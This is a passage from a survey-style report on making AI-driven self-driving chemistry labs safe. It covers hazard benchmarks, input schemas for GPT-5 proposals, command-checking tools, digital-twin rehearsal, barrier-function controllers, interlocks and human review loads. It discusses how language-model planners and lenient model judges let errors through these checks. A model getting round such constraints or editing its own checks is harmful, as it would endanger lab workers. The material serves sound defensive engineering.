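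A robot also has to recognise hazards by sight. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 164 tasks, photographed at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then, in their own words, identified the hazards, rated the risk and wrote a plan. The correct response was to stop and alert someone if the risk was moderate, and to refuse the task if it was high. The March 2026 results include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have since been replaced by newer models.

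| | Multiple choice | Overall score, open answers | Correct rating of moderate and high risks | Plans that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 94.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 67.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 77.1% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 54.3% | 40.2% |

o3 had the highest multiple-choice score of these four models but underestimated almost half of the serious risks. According to Sun and colleagues, the models they examined tended to overlook transparent containers and focus on opaque, high-contrast objects. This is an unfortunate weakness in a room full of glassware. Sharper images helped, and so did explicit safety rules in the prompt.

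### Whether the next action fits what happened

Even a sound plan can become wrong partway through. *Labference* (2026) gives the example of loading two tubes of equal mass into a centrifuge, where they must sit opposite each other. If the first tube ends up in the wrong slot, the second must go opposite that slot instead of where the plan put it. A robot that kept to its original plan would leave the centrifuge unbalanced, and an unbalanced centrifuge can shake itself apart at high speed.

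The first trials used a weighing task. To reach 200 g from a reading of 150 g, the robot must add 50 g, and from 180 g it must add 20 g. If a weight misses the pan, the reading doesn't change, and the robot must base its next choice on that reading, not on the attempted move. The benchmark scores the choice separately from the movement. A GPT-driven system chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Some other robot policies, which turn camera images directly into movements, successfully picked up and transferred the wrong weight.

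With only ten trials, though, the GPT-driven system could still choose wrongly fairly often.

### From a benchmark score to a safe laboratory

A good score on *LabSafety Bench* is weak evidence that a model will act safely, because the benchmark's questions direct its attention to danger, whereas a chemist who requests a synthesis may not mention danger at all. AutoLabs, for example, reliably included the cooling step when the request mentioned cooling but often omitted it otherwise. In the Labference trials, a correct choice could still end with something falling to the floor. An average score of 86% also doesn't show whether the remaining 14% includes a hazard present in a particular laboratory.

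A bad score is also weak evidence of danger, because the benchmarks test the model and not the system around it. A model's ignorance of cryogenic liquids poses no risk in a laboratory that has none. If a model proposes heating a plastic vial to 500 °C and the software accepts only values up to 80 °C, the software rejects the proposal. The benchmarks are most informative about laboratories with few checks between the model's text and the equipment. In other laboratories, a chemist needs to know which wrong proposals get through the checks, and a test of the model alone can't show that.

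### A fixed form for proposals at Ginkgo Bioworks

One way to restore limits on the proposals is to make the model fill in a form. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did this in an autonomous laboratory that used GPT-5 to find cheaper mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the form in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. It is a schema written with Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether data follow stated rules.

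The schema has three levels. The top level describes a plate with 384 small wells, including its layout and controls. The second level describes each sample, which is one reaction mixture with a required number of repeats. The lowest level lists the reagents and volumes for each sample, which the software checks against the available stock and the permitted volumes. GPT-5 could not express "heat to 200 °C" in this schema. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that operate the equipment, and other code inserted GPT-5's mixtures into them.

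The schema rejected enough designs that the team generated twice as many as it needed. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates that ran. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for other reagents, so the total volume exceeded the intended 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, and the wells received only glucose and ribose.

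Two flawed plates in 480 is a good record, and neither was dangerous, but the mixtures were tiny, watery and mild. The schema was meant to ensure that the designs were valid and the machines could run them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the aim as preventing "paper experiments" that look plausible in text but that a robot can't carry out. The first flaw shows that a gap in a schema can go unnoticed until a proposal gets through it. If that proposal used a reagent that reacts violently, it might cause an accident before the laboratory could add the missing rule.

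The reagent list also grew during the project, because GPT-5 kept suggesting reagents that were not on it, and the team bought those it could find and added them for later rounds. For a hazardous reaction, the team would need to check what each new reagent could mix with in a well or waste bottle. Later in the project, the team also gave GPT-5 access to the schema. That can help a model produce valid designs, but the copy used for the final check should run where the model can't edit it, even by accident.

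### Checking quantities and names in code

AutoLabs reduces chemistry to three operations (add a chemical, set a parameter, transfer a liquid), so a programmer could write a schema for it fairly easily. The schema would list the permitted chemicals, amounts and temperatures for each operation, and software would reject anything else. The software could also use the running account of each vial's contents to check rules like *T* + 111*c* ≤ 120 after every step.

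The quantities in that account have to come from the finished procedure. AutoLabs has calculation tools, but its agents decide when to use them, and the versions that used reasoning throughout rarely did. When other versions called a tool for a 28% ammonia solution, they sometimes entered only the name "ammonia", so the tool returned the wrong concentration. Code that always recalculates every amount from the labelled stock removes the problem of skipped calculations. A list of stock bottles with fixed identifiers would remove much of the naming problem, because the model would have to choose a bottle from the list instead of describing one in its own words.

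Chemical identifiers matter even more when checking compatibility. DIC is also called N,N′-diisopropylcarbodiimide, and a rule that searches only for "DIC" would miss the full name. Looser matching can cause errors too. Panapitiya's group scored the procedures by treating chemical names as potential matches if they differed by up to five single-letter changes. That is reasonable for scoring, but in a safety check it could confuse sodium chloride (table salt) with sodium chlorite, a strong oxidiser, because the names differ by one letter.

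### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can check the whole procedure and might flag a hazard that no written rule covers, but there is little evidence that adding one helps.

In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, another model acted as a senior scientist and criticised and scored each design. The team could not establish that higher-scoring designs were better, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring. The reviews assessed scientific merit, so these results don't show whether such reviews would improve safety.

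In *LABSHIELD*, Sun's group had GPT-4o judge whether each plan was workable and safe. It gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6 and the human plans 88.4. Yet only 50.0% of GPT-5.2's plans matched what the experts had prescribed, compared with 85.4% of the human plans. Some of the mismatches may have been acceptable, since a task can have more than one safe plan, but Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge was too lenient and missed subtle safety violations. A newer judge might do better, but a laboratory can find out only by giving it procedures with known faults and counting how many it catches.

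A reviewer that rewrites procedures can also add mistakes, as the unnecessary water steps in AutoLabs show. Letting the reviewer reject a procedure or flag questions about it is therefore safer, and anything it changes should go through the fixed checks again. A failed check should block the procedure even if the reviewer approves it.

### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

A laboratory can also let the language model suggest the chemistry and have a constrained optimiser choose the temperature, concentration and time. The numerical search then has fixed ranges again, so the methods for known constraints apply to it.

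Some evidence suggests that this would also improve the search. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had language-model agents choose which genes to switch off over five rounds of 128 simulated experiments. In some runs they shuffled the results, so that each gene was paired with another gene's outcome. The shuffling made almost no difference. On one data set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 useful genes with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. The agents were apparently relying on what they had learned in training. Classical methods beat agents built on small open models on most of the data sets.

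An agent that ignores its results is less safe than a slow one, because it would also ignore a pressure reading that climbs from run to run. However, the models that Gupta and colleagues tested are old, and the system in the Labference trials did respond to the readings on its scale. GPT-5 also designed cheaper mixtures in its second round at Ginkgo after receiving the first round's results, although nobody ran a comparison with shuffled data. A laboratory could repeat the shuffling test on its own planner using old data, without running any reactions.

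Even with this division of work, the language model makes choices that affect the limits. If it changes the solvent, the optimiser needs a new rule before it can start. The numbers in that rule should come from measurements or a checked database. If the language model supplies them and underestimates the heat of reaction by half, the optimiser will apply a limit that permits a runaway reaction.

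## Checks between the proposal and the equipment

A planner's own records would not show that its figure for the heat of reaction was too low, so a separate check has to catch the dangerous setting. A laboratory can place checks in the software that passes commands to the machines, in a simulation of the laboratory, in the heater's controller, and in the hardware.

### Why the limits belong outside the planner

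One reason for separate checks is that planners make mistakes, such as GPT-5's unit-conversion error at Ginkgo Bioworks. Even an optimiser with flawless code can certify a bath temperature that causes a runaway if someone has given it too gentle a slope.

A planner's safety predictions also tend to be wrong in the same places as its predictions about results, as with the untried 140 °C in the first section, because both come from the same runs. Similarly, a language model that has never learned that DIC and Oxyma give off hydrogen cyanide in DMF will propose the pair, and will probably approve it when asked to review its own procedure. The two kinds of error are less likely to coincide when the safety limit comes from separate evidence, such as calorimetry.

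The last premise is that a check that shares no model or sensor with the planner will rarely fail on the same run as the planner. A pressure switch set to 6 bar trips at 6 bar whatever yield the planner predicted. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a dangerous setting and the check misses one dangerous setting in 100. If the misses are independent of the planner's mistakes, a dangerous run gets past the check once in 100,000 runs. The check can be much simpler than the planner, as long as it fails for different reasons.

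Layers of protection can fail for the same reason. Suppose one run in 1,000 would be dangerous without the check, and a thermometer that has slipped out of the mixture causes one in ten of those. If the check reads the same thermometer, it misses every dangerous run caused by the slipped thermometer and 1% of the other dangerous runs, so a dangerous run gets through about once in 9,200 runs. Making the check ten times better at catching the others improves that only to about once in 9,900. Having the check read a second thermometer would reduce the risk far more.

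*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) added a separate stop function to a physical wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. The function monitors a laser scanner and halts the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. It uses a different programming language from the navigation software, which makes a shared bug less likely, but both depend on the same scanner and computer. If the scanner missed a glass panel, the navigation software could steer the robot into it and the stop function would not react. The researchers shared these parts because their resources were limited, and they still aim to use separate processors and duplicate sensors.

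One person's mistake can also affect more than one layer. A chemist who types 150 °C instead of 105 °C into the planner may copy the same wrong figure into the heater's cut-out.

### Checking each command against rules

In the Hein Lab in Vancouver, a machine weighs out powders behind a glass door. A robot arm has broken the door because a programmer forgot the command to open it first. The machines' own limits could not prevent this, because moving the arm is normally a valid command and the arm's software has no record of the door.

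*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that intercepts every command and tests it against written rules. The rules came from three months of recorded commands, from the laboratory's scripts and from its researchers, who had the final say when the sources disagreed.

The rules treat each piece of equipment as one of four types: a container, a robot arm, a dosing system, or an "action device" such as a heater or stirrer. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. For example, the weighing machine's door must be open before the arm moves in. After the move, RABIT records that the arm is inside, and so blocks any command to close the door. Eleven of the rules are general, and four apply only to the Hein Lab. One of those four allows a container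 into the centrifuge only with its stopper on.

If a command breaks a rule, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. After each permitted command, it queries the devices for their actual state and raises an alarm if that differs from the expected state. These checks add about 0.03 seconds per command. Simulating the arm's path as well adds about two seconds, mostly because of the simulator's graphical display.

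Testing such a tool means deliberately giving dangerous commands, which could wreck the laboratory if the tool is faulty. The group therefore worked in three stages. They first tested the movements of a single arm in a simulator. They then used a testbed with two cheap robot arms and mock-up devices, some made of cardboard, where real collisions would cost little. Finally, they tested the tool in the working laboratory.

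For the hardest test, a collaborator acted as a careless programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts. RABIT caught eight. After the group revised it, it caught 12, including all six that could have broken expensive equipment, and with the simulator's help it caught 13. It raised no false alarms. But the group made the revisions after seeing what RABIT had missed, so 13 out of 16 probably overstates how well it would catch new mistakes. Wattoo and colleagues also warn against treating the figure as a detection rate for everyday use.

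The errors it missed had quite different remedies:

| What RABIT missed | Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms colliding | Converting both arms' positions to one coordinate system gave an average error of 3 cm | Move one arm at a time, or put a software "wall" between them |
| A held vial hitting the platform | The rules ignored the extra length of the vial | Include the held object in the arm's dimensions |
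| An arm silently skipping an impossible move | The arm reported no error and went straight to its next position | Simulate the whole path |
| An experiment continuing without a vial | The gripper had no sensor to show whether it held anything | Add a sensor or camera |

No rule can test something that nobody measures, so the missing vial needed new hardware.

RABIT mainly guards against mechanical accidents. Its only general rule about the size of a setting requires a value such as temperature to stay below a preset threshold. With a threshold of 80 °C, RABIT would allow the hypothetical vial reaction at 80 °C and 0.8 mol/L, which can reach 169 °C. To block it, a chemist would have to add the linked rule *T* + 111*c* ≤ 120 and give the software a reliable concentration value.

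The description of the laboratory can also contain errors. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the details of one set-up and another four correcting them. One mistake was a wrong plus or minus sign in a position. An error like that could make the check approve a collision.

Frequent false alarms are also a problem, because staff may turn off a check that keeps interrupting harmless experiments, and it then can't block a dangerous one. Staff at the nearby Berlinguette Lab told the group that they had stopped using safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions.

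Newer systems apply similar checks to language-model agents. *LabEvolver* (2026) checks whether each command is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment, and is physically feasible. For example, it would block a command for a robot arm to pick up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. *LabGuard* (2026) turns safety rules written in ordinary language into automatic guards, but it was tested only in simulation.

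### Rehearsing the run in a digital twin

A digital twin is a software model of a laboratory, continually updated with data from the real equipment. Software can use it to simulate a whole procedure before the equipment moves any liquid. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin called VERID, built at Google around a pipetting robot. VERID records where each plate is, how much liquid each well holds, which pipette tips are unused and which plates have lids.

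The live record matters because the same command can be safe at one point in an experiment and unsafe later. For example, an added 200 microlitres fits in an empty well but would make a nearly full one overflow.

When an AI agent submits a block of commands, VERID copies the twin's current state and runs the block on the copy, fast-forwarding through the waiting times. It rejects the block if, for example, a pipette would draw air from an empty well or enter a plate with its lid on. Every block must pass this rehearsal before the agent can send it to the robot, and VERID checks the block again when the agent sends it, in case something has changed since.

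In one trial, an agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two groups of four.

The rehearsal didn't catch an error caused by mixing, which left a film of concentrated dye inside seven of the eight tips. The film added about 41% to a 12-microlitre transfer. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so it seemed to deliver far less dye than the others, but the agent designed a further experiment and found that the eighth tip was accurate. In another trial, each step of a dilution should have halved the amount of dye, but pipetting at the very bottom of the wells carried 68–70% of it forward. The agent blamed poor mixing, and a person later found the cause by watching video of the wells.

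These errors spoil a measurement in an experiment with dye, but in the hypothetical vial reaction, 41% too much reactant could use up nearly all of the 20 K safety margin, much as the mislabelled stock solution did in the earlier example.

VERID's simulator tracks liquids, positions, pipette tips and time. Delley and colleagues say that it also applies rules about incompatible chemicals, but all their trials used water and food colouring, so the trials don't show how well those rules work. To predict a runaway reaction, the simulator would also need a model of the reaction's heat, which is hardest to build for a reaction nobody has run.

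A persistent digital twin could still help prevent incompatible chemicals from different experiments from mixing in the waste bottle, a hazard that single-proposal checks miss. If the twin tracked the bottle's contents in as much detail as it tracks the wells, software could block a solvent on Thursday because an oxidant went into the bottle on Monday.

### Limits that act during the run

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish the conditions that software sets, those that occur, and those that instruments measure. A heater might have a setpoint of 80 °C while the mixture is at 92 °C and the thermometer reads 88 °C. Rules and rehearsals check the setpoint. A run-time limit acts on the thermometer reading, which is closer to the actual temperature but still 4 °C too low.

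The simplest run-time limit switches off the heater at 100 °C. That may be too late, because a hot metal block goes on warming the mixture after the power is off. A control barrier function slows the approach to the limit instead. It starts from a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For a limit of 100 °C, *h* = 100 − *T*. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left:

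rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

For temperature, this means

heating rate ≤ γ × (100 − *T*)

where γ is a rate constant that the engineer chooses. With γ at 0.1 per minute and the reactor at 90 °C, the highest permitted heating rate is 0.1 × 10, or 1 K per minute. If the planner asks for 5 K per minute, the controller allows 1.

| Temperature | Highest permitted heating rate | Planner asks for | Controller allows |
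|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 6 K/min | 5 K/min | 5 K/min |
| 70 °C | 3 K/min | 5 K/min | 3 K/min |
| 90 °C | 1 K/min | 5 K/min | 1 K/min |
| 99 °C | 0.1 K/min | 5 K/min | 0.1 K/min |

A reactor that starts at 90 °C and heats as fast as the rule allows takes 23 minutes to reach 99 °C, and it never crosses 100 °C. When several limits apply, the controller looks for the command that meets all of them and differs least from the planner's request, so a request that already meets them passes unchanged.

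A larger γ saves time but leaves less margin for delays. With γ at 1 per minute, the controller would allow heating at the full 5 K per minute up to 95 °C. If the thermometer lagged by a minute, the mixture would already be at 100 °C when the reading reached 95 °C.

A frozen reading is worse, because if it stays at 88 °C, the controller will keep allowing heat whatever the actual temperature. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a run-time monitor that blocks further commands and starts a safe response when a reading is outdated. The monitor would keep running while the planner waits for a reaction to finish.

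Simpler run-time protection, with no barrier function, already works on real equipment. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes a software platform for automated laboratories and a trial with a cell that splits water. When dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, the software switched the cell from a fixed current of 1.5 amperes to a fixed voltage to protect the catalyst until the water improved. The current then fell to about 0.69 amperes.

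### When no command is safe

A controller with a barrier function can choose only among the commands that the equipment can carry out. Suppose the reactor is at 90 °C, where the rule allows a total rise of 1 K per minute, and the strongest cooling removes 4 K per minute. If the reaction alone would heat the mixture by 3 K per minute, the controller has to cool by at least 2 K per minute, which it can do. If the reaction would heat it by 8 K per minute, full cooling still leaves a rise of 4 K per minute, so every available command breaks the rule. The mixture passes 100 °C in about two and a half minutes, or sooner as the reaction speeds up.

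*Safe-SDL* proposes barrier functions for self-driving laboratories and states that they assume the controls have enough influence over the safety-relevant quantity. The controls no longer have enough influence once too much unreacted material is in the vessel.

The limit therefore has to apply earlier, when the pump adds the reactant. In the hypothetical reaction, each mole per litre of unreacted material can heat the mixture by 111 K. If the mixture is at 90 °C and must not exceed 100 °C even with no cooling, the vessel can hold at most 10/111, or 0.09 mol/L, of unreacted material. The laboratory can still add 0.5 mol/L in total if the pump adds it slowly enough for the reaction to keep up. The check needs an estimate of how much has reacted, preferably from a measurement. If the reaction stalls because the mixture is too cold, the pump has to stop.

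Even comparing heating with cooling can miss a runaway reaction. *Oscillatory thermal instability* (2011) examines the reaction of methyl isocyanate with water, which caused the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The standard comparison of heating and cooling rates predicts no runaway, even if the surroundings slowly warm to 19 °C. The paper attributes the runaway to growing swings in temperature, which a comparison of steady rates does not show.

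### Interlocks, relief valves and small volumes

A barrier function is software, so it stops working if the computer crashes. The next layer should work without that computer. An over-temperature cut-out with its own thermometer can disconnect the heater through a relay, much as the interlocks on the Swiss proton accelerator stopped the beam independently of the optimiser.

A relief valve or rupture disk doesn't need electricity, since the pressure itself opens it. It needs to be large enough and have a safe outlet. A valve that vents hydrogen cyanide into the room protects the vessel but endangers the people there. Shields and sealed enclosures don't protect the vessel, but they keep glass and fumes away from anyone nearby.

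Small volumes reduce the demands on all these devices. One millilitre of the hypothetical mixture at 0.8 mol/L can release 160 joules. If all of that heat went into a 500-gram aluminium heating block, the block would warm by less than half a degree. A litre of the same mixture would release 160 kilojoules, far more than the block could safely absorb. A small volume still protects only if the heat leaves the vial in time, and the protection is lost when a chemist scales up the best result.

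For electrical and electronic protection, the main international standard is IEC 61508. It starts from a hazard analysis. Engineers have to state what each safety function must do and how quickly, and how much it must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines a safety integrity level. For functions needed no more than about once a year, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level | How often the function may fail when needed |
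|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the ordinary controls let a vial overheat once every two years, and the laboratory will accept one burst vial in 1,000 years. The cut-out may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it in level 2. This limit applies to the thermometer, logic and relay together, so a reliable thermometer cannot make up for a relay that sticks. Engineers also have to allow for shared causes of failure, guard against design mistakes, and test the cut-out periodically, because a stuck relay may go unnoticed until the cut-out is needed.

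The once-a-year condition may be hard for self-driving laboratories to meet. A planner that treats aborted runs as ordinary failures might trip the cut-out every week. The standard then sets the limit in dangerous failures per hour, so the laboratory cannot use the table above.

Mathematical proof can supplement testing, but its value depends on exactly what is proved. Benjumea and colleagues proved that whenever their stop function registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers the robot as stopped. The proof sets no time limit, because their proof tool could not express one. *Safe-SDL* cites their work as an example of proving that a robot stops within a set time, which is more than they proved. In the laboratory, the real robot stopped every time, including when the researchers moved obstacles into its path.

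### Why stopping can be dangerous

An interlock needs a safe state to put the equipment in. For a reaction that releases heat, switching everything off can be one of the worst choices.

| Equipment | Usual safe response | What can happen if it simply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | Switch off | Usually little, though some liquids solidify and block the tubing |
| Reagent pump feeding a vessel | Stop | Usually little, if stirring and cooling continue |
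| Pump through a hot flow reactor | Flush with solvent, or cool the reactor first | The mixture stays hot much longer than planned |
| Stirrer | Keep running | Reactants separate into layers, then react all at once when it restarts |
| Coolant pump | Keep running | The reaction's heat has nowhere to go |
| Robot arm | Put down what it is holding, then stop | Someone may bump into it and spill the contents |

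An emergency button that cuts all the power is correct for the first row, but it also stops the coolant pump, which needs to keep running. A laboratory can put the stirrer and coolant pump on a backup supply, and use spring-loaded valves that move to the safe position when the power fails. In Sathanapally's 180 °C flow reaction, the safety margin depended on the liquid continuing to flow, so an interlock that stopped the pump but left the heater on would create a new hazard.

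RABIT halts the experiment as soon as it finds a violation, because the Hein Lab preferred this. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that halting can be dangerous if the arm is holding something volatile. Benjumea and colleagues note that their robot might stop beside a hazard.

Pausing has the same weakness. In a trial of *UniLabOS* across three battery workstations, the researchers disconnected the station that assembled the cells, and the scheduler paused the tasks that depended on it while the others continued. Unassembled battery parts can wait for the connection to return, but a hot mixture would keep reacting during the pause. The safe response changes as a reaction proceeds, so someone has to decide it for each stage before the experiment starts.

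### Combining the checks

*Safe-SDL* is the most complete attempt to combine these layers. It starts from the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" described in the previous section. A language model learns mostly from text, so it can produce a well-formed procedure with the wrong temperature, steps in a dangerous order, or advice that chemists have since abandoned.

The gap also exists in small operations. "Transfer 10 microlitres from A to B" does not specify that the pipette must rise before it moves sideways. A program that reversed those two movements would still be valid code, but it would drag the tip into the side of the well.

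The framework would close the gap with operating limits, staged transactions and barrier functions. The operating limits describe everything the laboratory may do, including its highest temperatures and pressures, forbidden mixtures, areas that robots must avoid, and the required order of steps. Each command then goes through a transaction, an idea from databases, where a bank transfer either completes in full or leaves both accounts unchanged:

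1. The planner submits a request, and the software logs it.
2. The software reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and reads the sensors.
3. A digital twin simulates the whole change, including the conditions along the way.
4. The software tests the simulated result against the operating limits.
5. The equipment carries out the command under continuous monitoring.
6. The sensors confirm the result, and the software releases the equipment.

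A command that fails the simulation or the test does not reach the equipment. In the fifth stage, the barrier functions adjust commands that would approach a limit too quickly.

The comparison with databases fails at that stage because nobody can unmix two liquids the way software can restore an old account balance. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, a later paper from some of the same researchers, deals with this by marking irreversible operations in advance, so that they need a higher level of approval or cannot repeat automatically.

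The layers are also not fully independent, because the simulation starts from the same sensor readings that the barrier functions use. One false temperature could therefore cause errors in both, although *Safe-SDL* argues that a single failure would have to get through several independent barriers to cause harm. The paper recognises faulty sensors as a risk and recommends agreement between independent sensors before safety-critical steps, which would remove much of the problem.

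In its main chemical example, a planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The reasoning is good, because slow addition releases heat no faster than the cooling can remove it.

The paper calls this a documented intervention that prevented a thermal runaway on the UniLabOS platform, but *UniLabOS* reports no such event and no barrier function. Its chemical trial was a two-step synthesis that yielded 5.3 grams of product. Both papers use the abbreviation CRUTD for the transactions, but *UniLabOS* defines it differently, as create, read, update, transfer and delete, a way of keeping the digital record of materials in step with their real movements. Without further evidence, the catalyst example is better treated as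 an illustration than as a real accident that the framework prevented.

| Check | Evidence on real equipment | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to each command | RABIT, on a testbed and in a small trial at the Hein Lab | How many new errors it catches in daily use |
| Rehearsal in a digital twin | VERID, with water and food colouring | Prediction of heat, gas or dangerous mixtures |
| Transactions for materials | *UniLabOS*, in synthesis and battery work | The six-stage version in *Safe-SDL* |
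| Separate stop function | *Safe-ROS*, on one mobile robot | Full independence, and a proven stopping time |
| Barrier functions for reactions | None in these laboratory systems | Whether they keep a real reactor within its limits |

The later paper, from October 2026, still describes the combined safety gate as proposed and lists its hardware trials and safety statistics as pending. To test the gate, the researchers plan to introduce faults such as overheating, slipping grippers and lost connections. They would measure how many hazardous actions the gate intercepts, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. They would also run the system with the gate switched off, either in simulation or in a risk-assessed set-up with the physical interlocks still active. The gate would cover temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware.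 Chemical, pressure and biological hazards beyond those limits would need separate controls and a person's approval.

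## Human approval, monitoring and legal responsibility

A rule that some hazards need a person's approval does not specify what that person does. People can approve each proposal before it runs, or set limits beforehand and step in when something goes wrong. They can also answer for the outcome to an employer, a regulator or a court, whether or not they looked at the experiment. In a small laboratory one chemist may do all of this, but the jobs need different information and different amounts of time, and some become unworkable when a planner makes 1,000 proposals a week.

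### Approving each proposal

A reviewer who spends a 40-hour week on 1,000 proposals has 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough to compare a temperature with a tube's rating, but not to find out how a mixture decomposes. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the laboratory needs more than four full-time reviewers.

Some laboratories already work faster than that. Figures in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* imply that the OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks system tested roughly 4,000 mixtures a week for two months. A full-time reviewer would have had 36 seconds to check each one. Approving whole plates would have allowed more time per decision, but each plate held many different mixtures, so the extra time would have helped only if software had first picked out the unusual ones.

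A laboratory can sort proposals in the same way, by how close they are to a safety limit. Suppose a person reviews only those within 10 K of the limit in the runaway rule, *T* + 111*c* ≤ 120. If 1,000 permitted proposals a week were spread evenly, about 280 would need review, leaving more than eight minutes for each. But optimisers tend to propose settings at or near limits. In the pyridinium salt campaign described earlier, 19 of the 30 reactions the optimiser chose were at the maximum temperature. At that rate, about 630 proposals a week would need review, leaving less than four minutes for each.

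Reviewers may also stop paying attention. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, nearly everything they approve is harmless. *Chemist Eye* cites decades of research in which reliance on automation led to overfamiliarity, and uses it to explain why people stop wearing lab coats. Reviewers who have approved proposals all week are probably no more alert.

### Choosing among the software's options

Comparing two options can be quicker than judging one from scratch. In 2015, physicists at the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy and engineers at Google tried this on C-2U, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. No single number measured how good a plasma was, and nobody fully knew which settings would damage the machine. *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment* (Baltz, Trask and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, called the Optometrist Algorithm because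 an optometrist also asks which of two lenses looks better.

The software starts from a reference shot, a plasma pulse lasting a few milliseconds, and randomly changes about 20 controls. The machine runs the new shot. An expert then compares plots of both results and says which is better, or that they are about the same. The new shot becomes the next reference unless the expert judges it worse. In seven days of experiments and 150 shots, the search found settings at which the plasma gained more energy than it lost, for the first time on that machine.

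In this method, the expert judges results after the machine has run the settings. Baltz and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe combination may not become apparent until someone tries it. The expert can still stop the search from going further in a bad direction, for example by rejecting a shot that produced excellent plasma but would probably damage the machine if repeated. This helps limit damage that builds up over many shots, but it would not prevent a vial from bursting on the first run.

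Shots came about eight minutes apart, which is slow for a self-driving laboratory, but the first analysis took several minutes and left little time to prepare the next settings. The team therefore calculated all 512 shots that nine rounds of choices might require and loaded them more than an hour ahead. Such a list could also help with safety, because a program could check every shot against written limits before the first one ran.

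In Stricker and colleagues' method for developing cell cultures that make medicines, an expert chooses the recipe before the experiment. The planner proposes several recipes instead of one. For each, a dashboard shows the predicted amount of product, the uncertainty of that prediction, the chance that the product will be pure enough, and how well the recipe tolerates small errors in its settings. The expert sets minimum values for these figures and picks from the recipes that meet them.

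In the worked example, the expert at first accepts a 60% chance of sufficient purity, because the model still has little data. After six rounds, the expert raises the minimum to 90%. Only three recipes meet all the requirements, so the expert runs three cultures instead of five. Each culture takes two weeks, which leaves plenty of time to study the options.

The researchers simulated all the cultures, and to test how much the expert's skill matters, they used four fixed selection rules in place of people. The first rule always picked the recipe whose true result was best, which no real expert could know, and another always picked the worst. The first rule did best, as expected. This gives an idea of how much the choice can matter, but not of how well people choose. Stricker and colleagues warn that a biased or inconsistent expert could guide the search badly.

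An expert can also act only on what the dashboard shows. The limit here concerns purity, so a chemist using the same display for the hypothetical vial reaction would not see the peak temperature unless someone added it. The tolerance score would also need changing because it averages over the likely errors, which is reasonable for the amount of product but not for a sealed vessel that has to survive the worst error.

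### Setting limits and handling exceptions

If nobody approves individual proposals, people contribute mainly by setting limits beforehand and responding to alarms. Their workload then depends on how often things go wrong. For example, if 1% of 1,000 weekly runs need help, someone has to respond ten times a week.

When a fault stops the robots overnight at Berkeley's A-Lab, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can then look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

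If a reaction releases heat, the equipment has to reach a safe state before the student wakes up. The student's job is to find out afterwards what happened. Remote repair can also create a hazard, because a camera may not show a colleague who has just reached into the machine. A laboratory that allows remote restarts should have a switch in the room that blocks them.

Some faults don't set off an alarm. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of automated biology. A student who relies on Slack messages won't learn that a stock solution has slowly become more concentrated as its solvent evaporated.

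### AutoDNA and the missing approval step

Limits are easiest to write in advance when a person decides what the planner may vary. Tobias and Wahab describe a scale of autonomy that separates this decision from the choice of individual experiments. Software that makes both decisions is at the top of the scale.

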